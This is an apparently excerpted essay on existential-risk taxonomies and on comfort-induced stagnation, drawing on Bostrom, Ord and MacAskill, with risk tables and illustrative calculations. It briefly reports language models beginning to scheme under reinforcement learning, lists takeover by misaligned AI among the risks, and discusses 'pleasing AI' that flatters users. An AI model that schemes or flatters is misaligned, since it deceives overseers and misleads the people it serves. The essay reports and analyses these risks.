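| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential and that nobody can put right | Unconsummated realization, ephemeral realization |
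| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | None |

In an unrecovered collapse, civilization loses much of its technology and never gets it back. Bostrom expects that survivors of even a nuclear war would eventually rebuild, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery. Recurrent collapse is a long cycle of ruin and recovery. Its cause would have to bring down civilization every time without ever killing everyone.

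Plateauing means that progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below technological maturity. In 2013 Bostrom thought rapid social and technological change made this threat "appear less imminent". But he also described a stable global regime that might use constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain to make its own overthrow impossible. He thought a plateau was less likely to last over longer periods, because civilization would sooner or later rise above it or fall below it.

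In unconsummated realization, humanity develops mature technology but doesn't put it to good use. Bostrom's examples include a rich civilization of machines without conscious experience, and one that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient of a good future. In ephemeral realization, things go well at first but are bound to degenerate, for instance because rival factions burn up resources in a race to colonize space. Bostrom suspects that subsequent ruination would most likely come from hostile outsiders such as aliens. He sees no practical need to worry about it now, since people today can only help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

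### Where a comfortable halt belongs

If satisfied people give up research and their machines don't continue it, technology stops advancing, which is called plateauing. The outcome is unconsummated realization if AI brings technology to maturity but people don't use the capabilities it provides.

Bostrom explains in a footnote that a civilization can count as technologically mature without having built every possible technology, as long as it could develop and deploy them easily and quickly if it decided to. Idle people whose AI could design and launch a starship within a year would therefore already be technologically mature, even if nobody ever asked it to. So as AI improves, comfort becomes less likely to cause a plateau in Bostrom's sense and more likely to cause a flawed realization.

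Whether a comfortable plateau is classed as permanent stagnation or flawed realization affects who would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, so a permanent plateau counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone on it is happy. He notes that a catastrophe in this sense doesn't have to be bad all things considered. Flawed realization requires a value judgment, so people who disagree about whether contentment is a loss will disagree about whether it has occurred. The flaw must also be impossible to repair. People who could launch a starship next year can still recover what they have lost, unless something prevents them from ever wanting to.

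### Dystopias that people want

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses a simpler scheme in *The precipice* (2020). He divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, and describes the last as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

He divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want it and impose it on the rest. In an undesired dystopia, nobody does. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this, but nobody dares to be the first to stop.

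Ord calls a dystopia "desired" when most people favour it. For example, people might hand over everything to digital successors that turn out to feel nothing. He also counts worlds that renounce further technological progress as desired dystopias, because natural disasters would eventually destroy them.

Comfort-induced stagnation would be a desired dystopia, if it were a dystopia at all. Its residents would find it hard to recognize as one because they wouldn't be miserable, and misery is the usual evidence of a terrible society. Bostrom makes a similar point by imagining a genie that reliably grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed the best possible but was dismally flawed. Pleasing AI is much like this genie because it gives people what they approve of when they ask.

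But the word "dystopia" is a poor fit for a world where billions of people live well. Ord's definition requires a world with little or no value. A utilitarian who compares every future with the best one physics allows might apply the term to a world where everyone's life was permanently as good as the lives of the luckiest people in Denmark are now. Most people would be surprised to hear that world called terrible.

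### Estimates of the risks

In the same book, Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His total was one in six. Chivers compared this to Russian roulette in his review of the book for *The Spectator*.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and experts on particular risks estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The table gives each group's median estimate.

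| Danger | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dangers | 17% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 10% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3% | – | – |
| Other human-made dangers, including dystopias | 2% | – | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |

Ord's estimates include collapses and dystopias, while the tournament counted only extinction. The tournament's two groups of forecasters disagreed by a factor of about eight on AI. In AI Impacts' late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

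About four years after his book came out, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the existential risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw mixed developments in pandemics and AI. He found it encouraging that language models, unlike earlier game-playing systems, weren't inherently agents pursuing goals. By November 2025, in the podcast *#131 Toby Ord*, he was discussing language models that had begun to pursue goals and even scheme as a result of reinforcement learning, a change that came after all the numbers in the table.

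None of these estimates is about comfort. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that Ord's "other" category combines dystopias with nanotechnology, aliens, radical scientific experiments and microbes from other planets. His figure for all the dystopias in that category combined must therefore be below 2%, and a contented dystopia could account for only part of that.

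Ord's 10% for AI might also include some of the danger. The post notes that he didn't say exactly what he meant by unaligned AI. The term might cover systems that faithfully serve the values people think they have but not the values they would hold on reflection, which is close to the worry about pleasing AI. Ord thought each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and the post expresses surprise that he considered them even that precise.

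### An illustrative calculation

Without an estimate for comfort, any comparison has to use invented numbers. They are still useful for finding out which ones matter. Let $s$ be the chance that most of humanity stops striving and development halts, $m$ the chance that such a halt is permanent, and $\ell$ the share of the future's value that a permanent halt would destroy. The expected loss is

$$L = s \times m \times \ell$$

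With $s$ at 5%, $m$ at 2% and $\ell$ at 90%, the expected loss is 0.09% of the value of the future. For a 5% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 5%, about 56 times as much, because extinction is always permanent and destroys everything.

| What changes | $s$ | $m$ | $\ell$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 2% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Permanence ten times less likely | 5% | 0.2% | 90% | 0.009% |
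| Permanence ten times more likely | 5% | 20% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Every halt is permanent | 5% | 100% | 90% | 4.5% |
| A permanent halt destroys everything | 5% | 2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| A permanent halt destroys a tenth of the value | 5% | 2% | 10% | 0.01% |
| A halt is ten times more likely | 50% | 2% | 90% | 0.9% |

If stagnation destroyed all of the future's value, the estimate would rise only from 0.09% to 0.1%, but for someone who thinks a contented civilization has lost nothing, it falls to zero. The 2% figure for permanence is a guess, and changing it could raise or lower the estimate a great deal. Two people who agree about how much value would be lost could therefore still disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred.

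A high estimate of the chance that stagnation is permanent would mostly reflect the possibility of a world government with loyal AI. But that possibility is also part of the risk of totalitarian lock-in, so counting it under both would overstate the total risk.

The other dangers differ from comfort in more than size:

| Danger | Probability | Share of the future lost | Can people undo it? | Likely warning | Neglect |
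|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort-induced stagnation | Unknown, and very low for a permanent halt | From none to nearly all, depending on values | Yes, until something enforces it | Generations | High, though many people study parts of it |
| Extinction | 1–6% by 2100 in the 2022 tournament | All | No | From weeks for a pandemic to decades for some asteroids | Varies by cause |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | From under 1% to 10% in the estimates above | Probably nearly all | Probably not | Perhaps failed attempts, perhaps none | Falling |
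| Totalitarian lock-in | Very uncertain | Depends on the regime | Not once loyal AI enforces it | Years | High for the version that AI enforces |
| Collapse | Very uncertain | Little if civilization recovers | Usually | From minutes to decades | High for work on recovery |

A slow decline should be easier to stop than a pandemic if people react to the generations of warning it gives them. Ord says he learned from the Covid pandemic that a common threat unites people for only a few months before they divide along the usual lines. A decline over two centuries might never unite them, because each generation would see its own level of effort as normal. Still, they would have many chances to change course, unlike the victims of an engineered virus.

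Neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if the work would help. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that dystopias deserve more attention than they get, and notes that none of the seven problems 80,000 Hours was then recommending was a dystopia. The risk from comfort is less neglected than this suggests, though, because economists study productivity, teachers worry about homework, and AI companies test for flattery. Famous dangers can also become neglected. According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, then withdrew as the risk was rising.

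### Temporary stagnation and longer exposure

The calculation leaves out the 98% of halts that end, and a delay alone would lose humanity very little. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, but *The precipice* puts the annual loss at about one part in five billion of what humanity could have. At that rate, a thousand-year pause would lose about one part in five million. Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief" in this context.

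In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that a pause is dangerous for another reason. A civilization that stagnates after learning to build nuclear weapons and engineer viruses, but before learning to defend itself against them, remains in danger for as long as the stagnation lasts. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall unless she keeps going to the top. Bostrom makes a similar comparison to a rocket in mid-air, which could stay up longer by burning just enough fuel to hover but would still crash when the fuel ran out.

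Suppose that further progress would have removed a danger that has a probability $r$ of destroying humanity in any given century. A pause of $n$ centuries then adds

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

to the chance of extinction.

| Danger per century that progress would have removed | 300-year pause | 1,000-year pause | 10,000-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |

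If the temporary halts in the illustrative calculation lasted a thousand years and $r$ were 1%, they would reduce the future's value by about 0.47%, five times the reduction from the permanent halts. Someone who is sure that stagnation would end therefore still has a reason to avoid it.

This depends on the danger falling once progress resumes, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, sets out his argument. If a century of civilization is worth $v$, the risk of extinction this century is $d$, and the risk in every later century is $r$, the expected value of the future is

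$$V = \frac{v\,(1-d)}{r}$$

If existential risk is 20% in this century and in each later one, the future is worth four centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to four and a half. If the risk is 2% throughout, the future is worth 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk again adds only half a century. Reducing the risk becomes overwhelmingly valuable only if humanity is in a "time of perils", a fairly short dangerous period followed by very safe centuries. MacAskill's climber analogy depends on the same assumption, because there is no point in hurrying through a dangerous period unless a safer one follows.

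In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, growth first raises existential risk, then lowers it as richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the most worrying dangers come from new technology, and that more spending might not be enough to control them. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the perils. A commenter on Harris's summary objected that this possibility was most people's main reason for expecting the perils to end.

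AI has also weakened MacAskill's reasons for expecting a halt. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical post about the book, says he predicts one because new ideas are getting harder to find and people in richer countries have fewer children. By one conservative estimate, from economists at Stanford and the London School of Economics, each doubling of technological capability takes four times as much research as the one before. If the number of researchers stayed constant and one doubling took 10 years, the next three would take 40, 160 and 640 years.

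If the amount of research quadrupled every decade, the doublings would continue every ten years. Human populations can't grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers might, until chips, electricity or slow experiments limited it. AI can already do some research with little human direction, so a halt for lack of researchers looks much less likely than it did in 2022. If people became idle but their machines kept developing vaccines, they wouldn't be stuck in the dangerous period, so comfort prolongs the danger only if it also stops the machines.

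However, stagnation might be more dangerous now than it would have been in 2019. Ord warns that language models are increasing the number of people who could engineer a pandemic. He is hopeful about several defences, including better air filtration, germicidal ultraviolet light, and genetic sequencing that can detect a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms. Stagnation would be more dangerous if it began after the knowledge to engineer a pandemic had spread but before civilization had installed these defences.

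### Maxipok and its critics

Bostrom's rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, which he calls maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He claims that the rule directs limited goodwill to where it does the most good, but he doesn't claim that it is always right.

Maxipok makes no distinction between one OK outcome and another. A permanent halt that destroyed 90% of the future's value would count as a catastrophe, but one that destroyed 30% might not, because Bostrom's definition requires a drastic loss. MacAskill and Assadi, in their Forethought essay, think this leaves out too much. They compare an action $x$ with a baseline $b$ in which someone wastes the time or money they could have used. If $P$ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ is the expected value of the future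 when humanity does avoid it, the action's benefit is

$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

The first term is the value of making survival with good prospects more likely, and the second is the value of making such a future better. Maxipok includes only the first term.

They give the example of a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also make the world more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of civilization by 5% for the rest of time. If the future without it is worth 100, the first term is

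$$(1 - 0.99) \times 100 = 1$$

and the second is

$$1 \times (95 - 100) = -5$$

Maxipok recommends the government, although it makes the future worse by 4.

By the same formula, a mild loss of ambition can be important. Suppose there is a 95% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and that better rules for AI tutors would leave this unchanged but make the surviving civilization 2% more valuable. The benefit is 0.95 × 2, or 1.9, compared with 1 for a programme that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. But it is hard to show that rules for tutors would still have any effect after a million years, and most such rules seem unlikely to.

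In defence, Bostrom argues that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. He has suggested that many good-enough civilizations would gradually approach the best possible path. A contented civilization challenges this view because it could be good enough to satisfy everyone and have no wish to improve. MacAskill and Assadi object more broadly that different groups may divide up space. If a contented group held a third of the reachable stars and left them unused, the future might lose about a third of its value, making it neither very good nor very bad.

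They recommend working on any "grand challenge", meaning an event whose surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the illustrative calculation, permanent stagnation falls just short of that threshold, at 0.09%, and temporary stagnation easily exceeds it. Neither result should be relied on much, because the inputs are so uncertain.

### Stagnation from refusing AI

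Some people who care about the distant future have the opposite worry, that humanity will stagnate because it refuses to build advanced AI. They argue that without AI, human scientists may be unable to work out how to settle other stars or guard against every natural disaster. If governments banned advanced AI out of fear, people might live much as they do now for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed them. Humanity would have had only a tiny fraction of its possible future, so by that measure the loss would be almost as great as extinction this century. On this view, anyone who calls for a pause in AI development should count this risk among its downsides.

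Advanced AI may not be necessary. Without it, scientists would still have thousands of generations to work in, although shrinking populations would make their task harder.

A more direct reply is that a pause doesn't have to be permanent. If each year of delay loses one part in five billion of humanity's potential, a fifty-year pause would lose one part in a hundred million. The pause would lose far more, about 1.5% of the future's value, if it had a 1% chance of becoming permanent and exposed humanity to an extra 0.5% risk from other dangers. It would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 1.5 percentage points, which is about 15% of the AI risk on Ord's 2020 estimate of 10%. This calculation leaves out people alive today, some of whom would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

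The Los Angeles Review of Books asked Ord which existential risks humanity has to address as quickly as possible and which as carefully as possible. Asteroids belong to the first kind, because the danger continues until someone builds a defence. With AI, much of the danger comes from the transition itself, so extra time is valuable if people use it to prepare. If a pause lasted because everybody had grown comfortable with it, people would have little reason to prepare.
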